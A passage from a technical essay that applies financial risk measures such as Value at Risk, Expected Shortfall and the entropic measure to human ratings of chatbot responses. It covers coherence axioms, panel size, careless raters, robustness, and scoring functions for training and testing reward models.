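| Positive homogeneity | ρ(h × L) = h × ρ(L) | A position twice as large needs twice the capital | If everyone's loss doubles, so does the score |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) | Two portfolios need no more capital together than separately | Two responses score no worse together than the sum of their separate scores |

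A bank bears all its own losses, and a gain on one position can offset a loss on another. Raters are different people who can't compensate one another, so an axiom that is reasonable for a bank may not be for them.

Monotonicity is at least as compelling for people as for banks, yet some plausible scores violate it. Suppose a developer penalises disagreement by adding the standard deviation to the mean loss. If a response gives each of 100 people a loss of 2, its score is 2. If four of those losses fall to 0, the mean improves to 1.92, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.39, so the score worsens to 2.31 even though four people are better off and no one is worse off.

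Translation invariance keeps the score in rating points, but it also implies that adding one point of loss for everyone matters equally however badly served people already are. Many scores in economics transform each loss, average the results and then reverse the transformation. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, cite a result by Bruno de Finetti that only two scores of this kind, the mean and the entropic measure, satisfy both monotonicity and translation invariance. If we also require positive homogeneity, only the mean is left.

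Positive homogeneity requires that multiplying everyone's harm by a positive constant multiplies the risk by the same constant. When the constant only reflects a change of rating unit, few people would want it to alter which response scores best. But the axiom also implies that a response which does everyone twice as much harm is exactly twice as bad, and a developer could reasonably reject that value judgement.

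### When it makes sense to add losses

Subadditivity concerns the sum of two losses, which is meaningful for ratings if the same person bears both. One user may read several responses in a week, or one response may harm its reader in several ways, for example by being both insulting and wrong. The developer has to add the losses separately for each person, which requires knowing who gave each rating. Losses of 3 and 4 should also be about as bad together as a single loss of 7. Totals can exceed the top of the rating scale.

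Coherence can also be interpreted in terms of reweighting raters, without adding responses. ES is the highest average loss that limited reweighting of the raters can produce. Li and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, a measure is coherent exactly when it is the highest average loss over a fixed set of permitted reweightings. Choosing a coherent measure therefore means choosing which mixes of users to guard against. This is probably the better argument for coherence when losses belong to different people, because developers often don't know who will read a response.

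### Two responses that pass separately

Suppose 100 people use two responses. The first gives a loss of 10 to four users and 0 to everyone else, and the second does the same to four different users. At the 95% level, each response has a VaR of 0. When we add each person's losses, eight people each have a total loss of 10, so the VaR of the pair is 10. ES is 8 for each response and 10 for the pair, which is below the sum of 16.

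A team that used VaR to check each response separately would approve both responses and harm 8% of its users. With 25 such responses, each harming a different 4% of users, the system would harm every user once even though each response had a VaR of 0.

The ES of a pair of responses can never exceed the sum of their separate ES scores. The pair's ES is the average combined loss of the five people with the highest combined losses, which equals their average loss from the first response plus their average loss from the second. Neither average can exceed the ES of its response, which is the average of that response's five highest losses.

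*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that ES is coherent for any loss distribution with a finite average loss, including one with many tied losses. It also shows that a common shortcut, averaging every loss at or above VaR, is not coherent. In the example, each response has a VaR of 0, so the shortcut averages all 100 of its losses and gives 0.4, but it gives 10 for the pair. This is another reason to define the tail by headcount.

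In this example, VaR violates subadditivity only at levels above 92% and up to 96%, where the pair's VaR exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs. At 99%, each response has a VaR of 10, and so does the pair. But two responses that each harmed a different 0.9% of a large population would violate subadditivity at 99%. *A Note on Subadditivity of Value at Risks (VaRs)* (2025) proves that VaR violates subadditivity at some level unless the losses are comonotonic, which here means that users fall in the same order of loss under both responses, apart from ties.

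The result also depends on how much the two harmed groups overlap. The next table assumes a very large population. "Overlap by chance" means that being harmed by one response doesn't change a person's chance of being harmed by the other, so 0.16% of users are harmed by both.

| Measure | Sum of separate scores | Pair, different 4% | Pair, overlap by chance | Pair, same 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
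| VaR at 95% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| ES at 95% | 16 | 10 | 10.3 | 16 |
| Entropic, θ = 1 | 13.56 | 7.47 | 13.56 | 16.78 |
| Worst loss | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

If separate panels rated the two responses, the developer can't tell which of the last three columns applies. The sum of the ES scores still gives a ceiling of 16, but the sum of the VaRs doesn't give one. VaR also gives a perfect score when the same 4% suffer both harms.

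When the same people do worst on both responses, the ES of the pair equals the sum of their separate ES values. Emmer and colleagues call this property comonotonic additivity and consider it a natural complement to subadditivity. Under a measure with both properties, the pair's risk can be lower than the sum when the losses are spread across different people, but not when they always fall together.

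### A convex measure that is not coherent

The entropic measure satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance but violates positive homogeneity and subadditivity. If the same 4% of users suffer both harms, its score at θ = 1 rises from 6.78 for one response to 16.78 for the pair. Neither violated axiom allows the score to more than double here. Smaller values of θ don't prevent this. At θ = 0.1, the score rises from 0.66 to 2.28.

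It does satisfy a weaker condition, convexity, for any λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

ρ(λ × L₁ + (1 − λ) × L₂) ≤ λ × ρ(L₁) + (1 − λ) × ρ(L₂)

With λ at one half, the left side is the score of people's average losses over the two responses, and the right side is the average of the two scores. The same holds for longer series, so if every response in a conversation scores 2 or less, the users' average losses per response also score 2 or less. This is also true of ES but not of VaR, because when the two responses harm different people, eight users have an average loss of 5 and the VaR of the averages is 5.

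Föllmer and Alexander Schied proposed convex measures in 2002 as a more general class than coherent ones, and other researchers did so independently at around the same time. Föllmer and Weber note that a monotone, translation-invariant measure with any two of convexity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity must also have the third. A convex measure of this kind that isn't positively homogeneous therefore can't be subadditive.

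Föllmer and Weber consider homogeneity questionable in finance because it means that an acceptable position stays acceptable however much it is scaled up. This objection has little force for ratings because it concerns positions whose likely gains make up for their possible losses, and a loss scale that starts at 0 has no gains. Another of their reasons applies better to ratings. If a regulator accepts positions according to expected utility, and the utility function is strictly concave (each further loss reduces utility by more), the resulting measure is convex but not coherent.

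People might similarly judge that someone whom a chatbot has encouraged twice to cut off their family is more than twice as badly off as someone encouraged once. The entropic scores reflect this judgement, rising from 7.47 when the harms fall on different people to 13.56 when they overlap by chance and 16.78 when they coincide. ES is almost the same in the first two cases.

The opposing argument is that any compounding should appear in the losses. If two bad answers are worse than twice one bad answer, the developer can ask people after they have read both, and some may report a loss equivalent to 30 instead of 20. The entropic measure adds compounding even where it is implausible. Suppose an answer mildly irritates 4% of users, who give it a loss of 1 while everyone else gives it a 0. At θ = 1, the answer scores 0.07. If a second answer irritates the same people equally, the pair scores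 0.23, more than three times as much, although two small irritations are probably about twice as bad as one.

A developer who ranks single responses on a fixed scale loses little from the missing axioms. The cost is greater for one who checks a system piece by piece, because the separate scores no longer limit the total. Convexity offers a partial repair:

Ent(θ) of L₁ + L₂ ≤ Ent(2θ) of L₁ + Ent(2θ) of L₂

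To get an upper limit on the pair's score at θ = 1, the developer scores each response at θ = 2 and adds the results. In the example each response scores 8.39, and the sum of 16.78 equals the pair's score when the same people suffer both harms. For ten responses the developer would need θ = 10, at which each response scores 9.68, almost its worst loss. As responses are added, the repair therefore soon measures little more than the loss of the single unhappiest rater.

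ES and the entropic measure are more closely related than the axioms suggest. Föllmer and Weber show that both belong to a family called optimized certainty equivalents, which in terms of losses have the form

ρ(L) = the minimum over c of [c + mean of ℓ(L − c)]

For ES, the function ℓ(x) is max(0, x)/(1 − α), which gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula. For the entropic measure, it is (exp(θ × x) − 1)/θ. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) bases the family on an axiom about fairness, in which a coin toss decides which of two people bears which of two losses. The random assignment can increase their combined risk, but the axiom requires that a suitable transfer between them can bring the increase as close to zero as we like. Users can't transfer rating points, so the axiom is a weak reason to prefer the family for ratings.

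### The dispute over subadditivity

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) calls the subadditivity axiom "somewhat controversial". Artzner and colleagues justified the axiom by saying that a merger doesn't create extra risk, and Kou and Peng offer Bank of America's 2008 merger with Merrill Lynch as a counterexample. They also argue that a subadditive rule encourages banks to merge until they are too big to fail. A rule without the axiom may encourage a bank to split into subsidiaries, which can stop one unit's losses from bankrupting the rest. Ratings have no equivalent of this protection, because spreading harm over several separately checked responses doesn't protect the people harmed.

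They also defend VaR with evidence that it is subadditive in most situations that matter to banks. They cite later work by Daníelsson and others, which found that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail for a broad class of fat-tailed returns. Ratings are different, because a response that is fine for most people and terrible for 4% produces the kind of jump that stops VaR from being subadditive.

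Kou and Peng also object that the ceiling from subadditivity may be too high to be useful. In their example, an investor buys one option on a share and sells another. The pair can lose at most $5, but the separate margin requirements (the deposits a broker demands) add up to about $20. The ceiling can also be too low if the separate estimates are too low. Both problems can occur with ratings. The ES ceiling of 16 is well above the true value of 10 when the responses harm different people, and estimates from small panels are uncertain, so they may be too low.

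A stronger defence of VaR is that it correctly shows that more than 5% of users have a serious loss from the pair, and the mistake is judging the pair from separate scores. A developer who adds up each person's losses over everything they read doesn't need separate scores to set a ceiling on the combined risk. But a chatbot's users see too many combinations of responses to test them all. Subadditivity therefore matters most to developers who can only test responses separately.

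Kou and Peng replace subadditivity with comonotonic independence, which applies when three losses L₁, L₂ and L₃ all rank users in the same order. If L₁ scores better than L₂, it must still score better after each is mixed with L₃ in the same proportions. Their other axioms are monotonicity, a continuity condition, and the requirements that the score depend only on the loss distribution and that a constant loss get a score proportional to it. The mean, VaR, ES and the worst loss satisfy all these axioms. The entropic measure doesn't, because the axioms together imply positive homogeneity, which it lacks.

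They recommend median shortfall, the median loss in the tail, partly because it is less sensitive than ES to errors in the data or the model. Median shortfall at the 95% level equals VaR at 97.5%. It would give each response in the example a score of 10. But two responses that each harmed a different 2% of users would score 0 separately and 10 together, so the problem would remain for smaller groups.

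Acerbi and Tasche argue for ES because it is coherent for any loss distribution and easy to compute and estimate. Föllmer and Weber add that ES is the smallest convex measure that depends only on the loss distribution and never falls below VaR at the same level. ES is therefore the most lenient option for a developer who wants a score at least as strict as VaR and also wants separate checks to limit users' average losses.

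Coherence is a good reason to prefer ES to VaR, but it isn't enough to determine which measure to use. The mean satisfies every axiom in the table below and can still hide a badly served minority. The single worst rating satisfies them all too, although one careless rater can determine it.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity | Convexity | Comonotonic additivity |
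|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean plus standard deviation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| VaR, including median shortfall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ES | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spectral measures, including mixtures of the mean and ES | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropic measure | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
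| EVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Single worst rating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

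## How many raters a tail score needs, and what careless raters do to it

The coherence axioms treat the loss distribution as known, but a developer has only a sample from it. Suppose 4% of a large population would give response B a loss of 10 and everyone else would give it a loss of 1. B's true scores are then those in the running example, but scores computed from a panel's ratings may be very different.

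### How often a panel misses a minority

If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random panel of n raters includes none of its members with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of 4% and a panel of 10, that is 0.96¹⁰, or 66%.

| Group's share of the population | Missed by 10 raters | Missed by 20 | Missed by 100 | Raters needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% | 29 |
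| 4% | 66% | 44% | 1.7% | 74 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.07% | 99% | 99% | 93% | about 4,280 |

A quick way to get the last column is to divide 3 by the group's share.

With 20 raters or fewer, ES at 95% is the worst rating, so a panel of 20 gives B a score of 10 if it includes at least one member of the group (56% of the time) and 1 if it doesn't (44%). Neither is near the true score of 8.2. A score of 10 still ranks B behind response A, which scores 2, but a score of 1 puts B first.

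### Sampling error

The standard error of a score measures how much it typically varies from one random panel to the next. For ES with a large panel it is roughly

standard error of ES ≈ standard deviation of max(L − VaR, 0) / ((1 − α) × √n)

For response B, the loss exceeds VaR by 9 points for 4% of people and by nothing for the rest, so the excess has a standard deviation of 1.76. With 100 raters at a level of 95%, the standard error of ES is 1.76/(0.05 × √100), or about 3.5 on a score of 8.2. The mean of 1.36 has a standard error of 0.18. Reducing the standard error of ES to one point would take about 1,240 raters.

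The formula is rough here because B's losses take only two values and the scale stops at 10. Chen and colleagues prove an equivalent formula for losses that vary continuously. For B we can calculate the exact result, because the number of unhappy raters on a panel follows a binomial distribution.

| Unhappy raters out of 100 | Chance | VaR at 95% | ES at 95% | Entropic, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
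| 0 | 1.7% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.0% | 1 | 2.8 | 5.41 |
| 2 | 14.5% | 1 | 4.6 | 6.09 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 1 | 6.4 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 19.9% | 1 | 8.2 | 6.78 |
| 5 | 16.0% | 1 | 10 | 7.01 |
| 6 or more | 21.2% | 10 | 10 | 7.19 or more |

ES estimates have a true standard error of about 2.5 and average 7.5, below the correct 8.2. On average, panels make B look better than it is because an unlucky draw can raise its score by at most 1.8 points, while a lucky one can lower it by up to 7.2. VaR is no steadier in this case. Its true value is 1, but about one panel in five gives 10.

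The entropic score jumps from 1 to 5.41 with the first unhappy rater, then rises slowly with each additional one. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.49, but the true standard error is about 0.90, mostly because a few panels have no unhappy raters. The estimate is also too low on average for any loss distribution, because the logarithm is concave.

The problem is worse when severe losses are rarer. For the earlier response with a loss of 10 for 0.07% of people and 1 for the rest, the true entropic score at θ = 1 is 2.90. But 93% of possible panels of 100 people would give a score of 1, and nearly all the others would give 5.41, so almost none would come close to the true score. Raising θ to protect very small groups makes the score depend more on people the panel probably doesn't include.

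### One careless rater

Suppose all 100 raters are content with a response, but one reads the scale backwards and gives it a 10 instead of a 1.

| Score | All 100 give a 1 | One mistaken 10 | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| VaR at 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VaR at 97.5% (median shortfall) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| ES at 95% | 1 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| ES at 95%, leaving out the worst 1% | 1 | 1 | 7.75 |
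| Entropic, θ = 1 | 1 | 5.41 | 6.78 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.57 |

The slip alone puts this response behind A on ES and on the entropic score at θ = 1. It doesn't change VaR at 95%, because the same insensitivity that makes VaR miss genuine extreme ratings also protects it from mistaken ones.

Slips also add noise to comparisons. If each rater has a 1% chance of making this mistake, a response that everyone likes gets an ES of 1 from 37% of panels, 2.8 from another 37%, and 4.6 or more from the rest. A system that picks the lowest score from many equally good candidates mostly picks those whose raters happened to make no mistakes.

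### The robustness debate

Researchers in finance have argued about this sensitivity since before regulators chose ES. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) took 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio, added one more observation and recalculated both measures at 99%. VaR changed only by a limited amount however large the new loss was, while ES kept rising with it.

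They call an estimate robust if a small change in the loss distribution causes only a small change in the estimates computed from samples. ES and every other spectral measure fail this test. They conclude that subadditivity and robustness conflict, and suggest that this may explain why many practitioners were reluctant to adopt coherent measures.

Their compromise is to average VaR over a range that excludes the very worst losses, as in the table row that leaves out the worst 1%. That row excludes the single slip and still gives B a poor score, but the measure isn't coherent, and it would also exclude a real group that made up 1% of raters.

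Kou and Peng recommend median shortfall, which at a level of 95% is the 98th of 100 sorted losses, so it tolerates two careless raters but not three. They admit that it doesn't measure losses beyond that point, but argue that ES can also fail to reveal a very large loss if the loss is rare enough. With ratings, for example, ES at 95% is 2.8 whether one rater in 100 has a loss of 10 or three have a loss of 4, if the rest have a loss of 1. Median shortfall is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the response with the more severe harm gets the better score.

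Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to the pass-or-fail robustness test because it treats two loss distributions as close even if their tails are completely different. A measure can therefore pass only if it is largely insensitive to the tail, and even the ordinary mean fails. They propose using an index of how robust a measure is instead, since more robustness means less sensitivity to the tail.

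The formal objection to ES also depends on losses having no upper limit. Cont and colleagues let the user restrict the test to plausible distributions, and on a scale from 0 to 10 no loss can exceed 10. ES passes this restricted test, because one rater in 100 can move ES at 95% by at most two points. That is still 20 times as far as the same rater could move the mean, so the practical objection remains.

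VaR settles on one value as the panel grows only where the percentile is unique. If exactly 5% of a population would give a 10 and the rest a 1, VaR at 95% is 1 in about half of large panels and 10 in the others, however large the panels get. ES settles at 10. This illustrates Acerbi and Tasche's remark that ES can be estimated effectively even where the usual VaR estimators fail.

Emmer and colleagues reply that large losses in finance and insurance are usually real, and that insurers may well record large claims more accurately than small ones. This argument is weaker for ratings, because an insurer investigates a $10 million claim, but nobody checks whether a rater chose 10 by a careless click. Their other reply, that the purpose of ES is to respond to extreme losses, applies to ratings too.

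Optimising a risk measure can change how robust it is. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, study what happens when an investor chooses the best position under one model and the truth is slightly different. In many simple problems, positions that minimise VaR are fragile, and those that minimise ES generally aren't. The earlier change of style, which gave 95 people a loss of 1.9 and five a loss of 10, shows why. If the true harmed share is 6% instead of 5%, VaR jumps from 1.9 to 10, while ES is 10 in both cases.

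This result concerns small errors in the model and doesn't make ES reliable with small samples. *The instability of downside risk measures* (2008) reports that when investors use ES to choose portfolios, it is much more sensitive than the variance to differences between samples. Selection has a similar effect on ratings. Suppose a developer compares one response like A with 16 like B, has a separate panel of 100 people rate each, and picks the response with the lowest ES. Each panel rating a response like B has a 1.7% chance of missing the unhappy minority, but there is a 24% chance that at least one of the 16 panels misses it and a response like B wins. If the same 100 people rate every response and the same minority dislikes every response like B, that chance falls to 1.7%.

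Cont and colleagues are right, in the case of ratings, that a single mistake can matter too much. But at the 95% level, the tail of a 100-person panel contains only five ratings, and checking those five is better than adopting a measure that would ignore them even if they were genuine.

### Separating mistakes from dissent

The most direct way to check whether a 10 is sincere is to ask the same people again. Suppose that 4% of people sincerely give a 10, and that each rating has a 1% chance of being an accidental 10. About 80% of first-round 10s are then sincere, compared with more than 99% of those that the same person repeats. If only 0.1% of people sincerely give a 10, these figures fall to 9% and 91%.

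These figures assume that slips are independent. Someone who has misunderstood the scale will make the same mistake twice, so it helps to show raters their answer in words ("you said this response was extremely harmful") and ask for a reason. Rechecking only the tail also corrects mistakes in only one direction, because a harmed person who clicked 1 by accident is not asked again. A developer can estimate how common this mistake is by rechecking a random sample of the other raters.

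Quality checks should test whether raters pay attention, not whether they agree with the majority, so that they don't remove sincere dissenters. A developer can hide an instruction to choose a particular number, repeat an item later in the session, or look for implausibly fast answers.

Agreement scores can mislead a team about both rater carelessness and panel size. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of image annotation, simulated groups of annotators who follow different conventions. Agreement fell when two sizeable camps disagreed, even if there were more annotators overall, so low agreement does not by itself indicate carelessness. When all annotators shared one convention, agreement improved little beyond six to eight raters. A panel of that size is reasonable for finding the consensus, but a panel of eight has about a 72% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 4%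 of raters.

If a check flags some raters, the developer can report the tail score with and without them. A large difference is a reason to read what those raters wrote before deciding which score to use.

### Intervals and empty tails

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might change with a different panel. The developer draws 100 ratings at random from the panel's 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. The developer does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval. For ES on response B, the interval runs from 2.8 to 10, so the panel gives good evidence that B is worse than A, but B's exact score is very uncertain.

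The bootstrap fails when the panel includes nobody from the minority. If all 100 raters give a 1, every resample contains only 1s, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. We can get a better upper limit by calculating how large a group the panel could have missed. If 2.95% of the population would give a 10 and the rest would give a 1, a panel of 100 would miss the whole minority 5% of the time. So 100 ratings of 1 are compatible with a population ES of about 6.3.

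Resampling single ratings also gives intervals that are too narrow when the same people rate many responses, because one harsh rater affects all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) uses two resampling methods that account for this. If everyone rates everything, the method draws a set of items and a set of raters, and keeps every rating those raters gave those items. If raters work in batches, the method draws batches first, then items and raters within each batch. Both methods require rater identifiers that stay the same across items.

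### Borrowing strength from other ratings

When a developer can't get 100 raters for each response, pooling the ratings of similar responses gives a larger sample. This works if the responses share the same fault. If ten versions of an answer all recommend the same unsafe dose, 20 raters per version give 200 ratings of that advice. But if only one of the ten is like B and everyone gives the others a 1, pooling masks the harmful version, because the pooled ES is just 1.72.

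A statistical model can pool more gradually by learning how the average and spread of ratings depend on a response's text. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that pairwise choices alone can't determine the spread in such a model, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Two extra labels per response, for whether it clears a low bar of quality and whether it clears a high one, are enough to determine both the average and the spread. But the paper's model assumes a bell curve. A bell curve with B's mean and standard deviation has an ES at 95% of only 5.0, because it can't represent a small group far from everyone else.

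Oversampling is more efficient if the developer knows who is at risk. Suppose everyone who would give B a 10 belongs to a group that makes up 10% of the population, and 40% of that group would do so. A developer can recruit 50 raters from the group and 50 from outside it, then weight each set by its true share of the population. These 100 raters estimate the harmed share, 4% of the population, as precisely as 800 raters drawn at random would.

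The weights make mistakes by raters from outside the group affect the score more, because each of these raters now counts for 1.8% of the population instead of 1%. If everyone is content and one of these raters gives a 10 by accident, ES rises from 1 to 4.2, compared with 2.8 in an unweighted panel. An oversampled panel therefore needs more careful checks on the people outside the group.

### More responses or more raters

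With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between rating more responses and getting more ratings for each one. Recent studies disagree about which is better, largely because they measure different things.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examines how many ratings it takes to tell two models apart. For a measure based on average error, the smallest sufficient total ranged from 200 ratings on one dataset to 10,000 on another. On six of the seven datasets, the best design at that total used 50 or 100 ratings per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) present a framework for finding the best split between the number of items and the number of raters per item. The Decoder reports that about 1,000 ratings can be enough with the right split, which is many items with few raters each for majority votes, and few items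 with many raters each for capturing the range of opinion.

Pandita and colleagues find the same pattern on the 350 DICES conversations. They compared a model that matched human raters with a copy in which they had randomly changed 30% of the answers. They needed 5,000 ratings to detect the difference from majority verdicts, with 40 raters per conversation, but only 1,000 to detect it from the full spread of verdicts, with 100 raters for each of ten conversations.

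On a set of toxicity ratings, majority verdicts worked best with a single rater per comment. That test required 2,500 ratings when the analysis accounted for raters working in batches. Ignoring the batches gave an estimate of 500, a fifth of the number needed.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for predicting how a panel will label emotions. At all 15 budgets tested, spreading ratings across items did better than concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was significant at 14. Extra votes on the same item soon became less useful. On one dataset, the first additional vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 and the second by 0.221.

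None of these studies measures a tail score, but the example of response B suggests how to apply them. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 ratings and uses them on 100 responses like B, with ten new raters for each. The developer would estimate the overall share of harmed readers at 4%, give or take 0.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to compare two models. The same ratings would be useless for choosing among the responses, because about 66 of the 100 would appear to have no harmed readers.

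A developer who needs both can work in two stages, for instance by getting five ratings for each of 100 responses and then 100 more for each of the five most promising. The second stage needs new raters, because if the same few people rate everything, a group missing from the first stage will also be missing from the second, however many ratings the developer collects.

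## Testing predicted tail scores against real ratings

During training, a model may write millions of responses that nobody will rate. To reward the ones with the best tail scores, a developer needs a reward model that predicts each score from the text alone. The developer then needs a way to train this model, compare it with other reward models, and check that the chosen one doesn't understate harm.

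A tail score computed directly from ratings doesn't need this testing. Once 100 people have rated response B, we can calculate its ES at 95%, which is 8.2. Forecasts are harder to check because nobody observes a tail score directly. Each new rater supplies only one loss, much as a bank that forecasts tomorrow's ES then sees only tomorrow's profit or loss.

### Penalties that reward the right forecast

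A scoring function gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The most familiar one is squared error. Its average over raters is lowest when the forecast is the mean loss, so it suits a reward model that predicts means but is useless for testing one that predicts tails. For response B, forecasting the mean loss of 1.36 gives an average squared error of 3.1, while forecasting the true ES of 8.2 gives 49.9.

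This kind of mismatch can favour absurd forecasts. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset and three forecasters. One knew the process that generated the data and forecast its mean each day, one always forecast 5, and one always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, absolute error ranked the constant 0.05 first and relative error ranked the constant 5 first. The informed forecaster came first only under squared error, the one penalty tested that matches the mean.

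A measure is elicitable if some scoring function has its lowest expected penalty at the measure's true value and nowhere else. VaR is elicitable through the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. If x is the forecast and y is a rater's loss, then

penalty = α × (y − x) if y is above x, and (1 − α) × (x − y) otherwise

At the 95% level, each point the forecast is too low adds 0.95 to the penalty, and each point it is too high adds 0.05. The table shows the average penalty over 100 raters.

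| Forecast x | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.342 | 0.285 |
| 2 | 0.352 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.372 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.432 | 0.435 |

The lowest penalties are at 1 for B and 4 for C, which are their VaRs.

The entropic measure is elicitable too, with the penalty

penalty = exp(θ × (y − x)) − θ × (y − x) − 1

To find the best forecast, let m be the mean loss and M the mean of exp(θ × L). The average penalty is then

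M × exp(−θ × x) − θ × (m − x) − 1

As x rises, the penalty changes at the rate θ × (1 − M × exp(−θ × x)). This rate is negative when exp(θ × x) is below M and positive when it is above M, so the penalty is lowest when exp(θ × x) = M, which gives x = (1/θ) × log(M) = Ent(θ). The penalty is adapted from one that Gneiting lists for the mean of a positive quantity, with exp(θ × L) in place of L.

At θ = 1, this penalty is about 8 for a forecast that is nine points too high and about 8,100 for one that is nine points too low. A few severe ratings can therefore dominate training. A smaller θ or a shorter scale would make training more stable.

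### Why ES has no scoring function of its own

Two groups of raters with different losses can have the same ES at a level of 50%, which is the average loss of the worse-off half. If everyone in a group has a loss of 1, ES is 1. If 75% have a loss of 0 and 25% have a loss of 2, the worse-off half has equal numbers of 2s and 0s, so ES is also 1.

If we pool the groups in equal numbers, 12.5% of the combined raters have a loss of 2, 50% have a loss of 1 and 37.5% have a loss of 0. The worse-off half contains all the raters with a loss of 2 and some of those with a loss of 1, so its average loss is (12.5 × 2 + 37.5 × 1)/50 = 1.25.

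Suppose some scoring function did elicit ES. A forecast of 1 would then have a lower expected penalty than 1.25 in each group. The expected penalty in the pool is the average of the expected penalties in the two groups, so 1 would also have a lower expected penalty than 1.25 in the pool. But the pool's ES is 1.25, so 1.25 should have the lower expected penalty there. This is a contradiction, so no scoring function elicits ES.

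*Coherence and elicitability* (2013) states that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable measure, any mixture of them must also have that value. VaR meets this condition. The entropic measure does too, because two groups with the same Ent(θ) have the same mean of exp(θ × L), and pooling them doesn't change that mean. Gneiting proved that ES fails the condition for any class of distributions that includes those with finitely many values, which covers every rating scale.

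Mixing ES with the mean doesn't produce a measure that is elicitable by itself. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) note in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that the mean is the only spectral measure with this property.

### Scoring VaR and ES together

Fissler and Ziegel also found the repair. ES becomes elicitable if the forecaster supplies VaR as well and a single penalty covers the pair. They describe a whole family of such penalties, from which Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, picked out two that are convenient in practice. If v is the VaR forecast and s the ES forecast, one of them amounts to

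penalty = [v + max(0, y − v)/(1 − α)]/s + log(s) − 1

The average of the square-bracketed term over raters is Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula. It is lowest when v equals VaR, and its value there is ES. The average penalty is then ES/s + log(s) − 1, which is lowest when s equals ES. The table applies the penalty to response B at 95%.

| VaR forecast | ES forecast | Average penalty |
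|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.79 |

The true pair scores best, but the forecast with the correct ES of 8.2 and a VaR of 4 scores worse than the one with an ES of 10 and a VaR of 1. This is a drawback of the repair, and *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) also notes that the penalty can be used to compare joint forecasts, but not to determine which of two models is better at ES alone.

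Several details matter for ratings. Changing from a ten-point to a hundred-point scale adds log(10) to every penalty, so comparisons between models stay the same. The formula requires a positive ES, and if everyone gives a response a 0, ever smaller forecasts earn ever lower penalties without limit. Nolde and Ziegel's other penalty avoids that problem:

penalty = [v + max(0, y − v)/(1 − α) + s]/(2 × √s)

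It falls no lower than zero when every loss is 0, though it does depend on the rating unit.

Fissler and Ziegel's theorem assumes that the percentile is unique, which is not always true of ratings. If exactly 5% of raters give a 10 and the rest give a 1, any VaR forecast from 1 to 10 gets the same penalty. The best ES forecast is still uniquely 10, so the ambiguity does little harm.

An earlier joint penalty by Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely is less suitable because it works only if ES is always below some fixed multiple of VaR. If a response has a loss of 0 for 96% of raters and 10 for the rest, its VaR is 0 and its ES is 8, so no multiple is large enough.

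Developers can also train on the joint penalty. Dimitriadis and Bayer (2017), in *A Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression Framework*, used it to fit a regression that predicts the quantile and the expected shortfall from the same inputs. Versions of the penalty that rank predictions the same way in any unit of measurement gave more accurate estimates and ran faster. They minimised the penalty because solving directly for the point where its slope is zero was unstable. A reward model could be trained the same way, with two outputs, v and s, constrained so that s is never below v.

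Each rating contributes one penalty, so such a model can learn from a few ratings on each of many responses instead of a full panel for each, provided that features of the text predict which responses have bad tails. But Dimitriadis and Bayer's guarantees assume that outcomes vary continuously and that the regression is linear in its inputs. A large neural network trained on whole-number ratings satisfies neither assumption.

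A developer who prefers to average the mean and ES can add a third output for the mean and add its squared error to the joint penalty. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) also adds scoring functions together to elicit several measures at once. The spectral measure with ψ(u) = u²⁰, which is the expected worst loss among 20 raters, is simpler. If each response has 20 independent raters, the squared error between the forecast and their highest loss elicits it.

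### Expectiles

Some researchers looked for a single measure that is both coherent and elicitable. Expectiles at levels of at least one half are the only ones. The expectile at level τ (tau) is the value x that satisfies

τ × mean of max(0, L − x) = (1 − τ) × mean of max(0, x − L)

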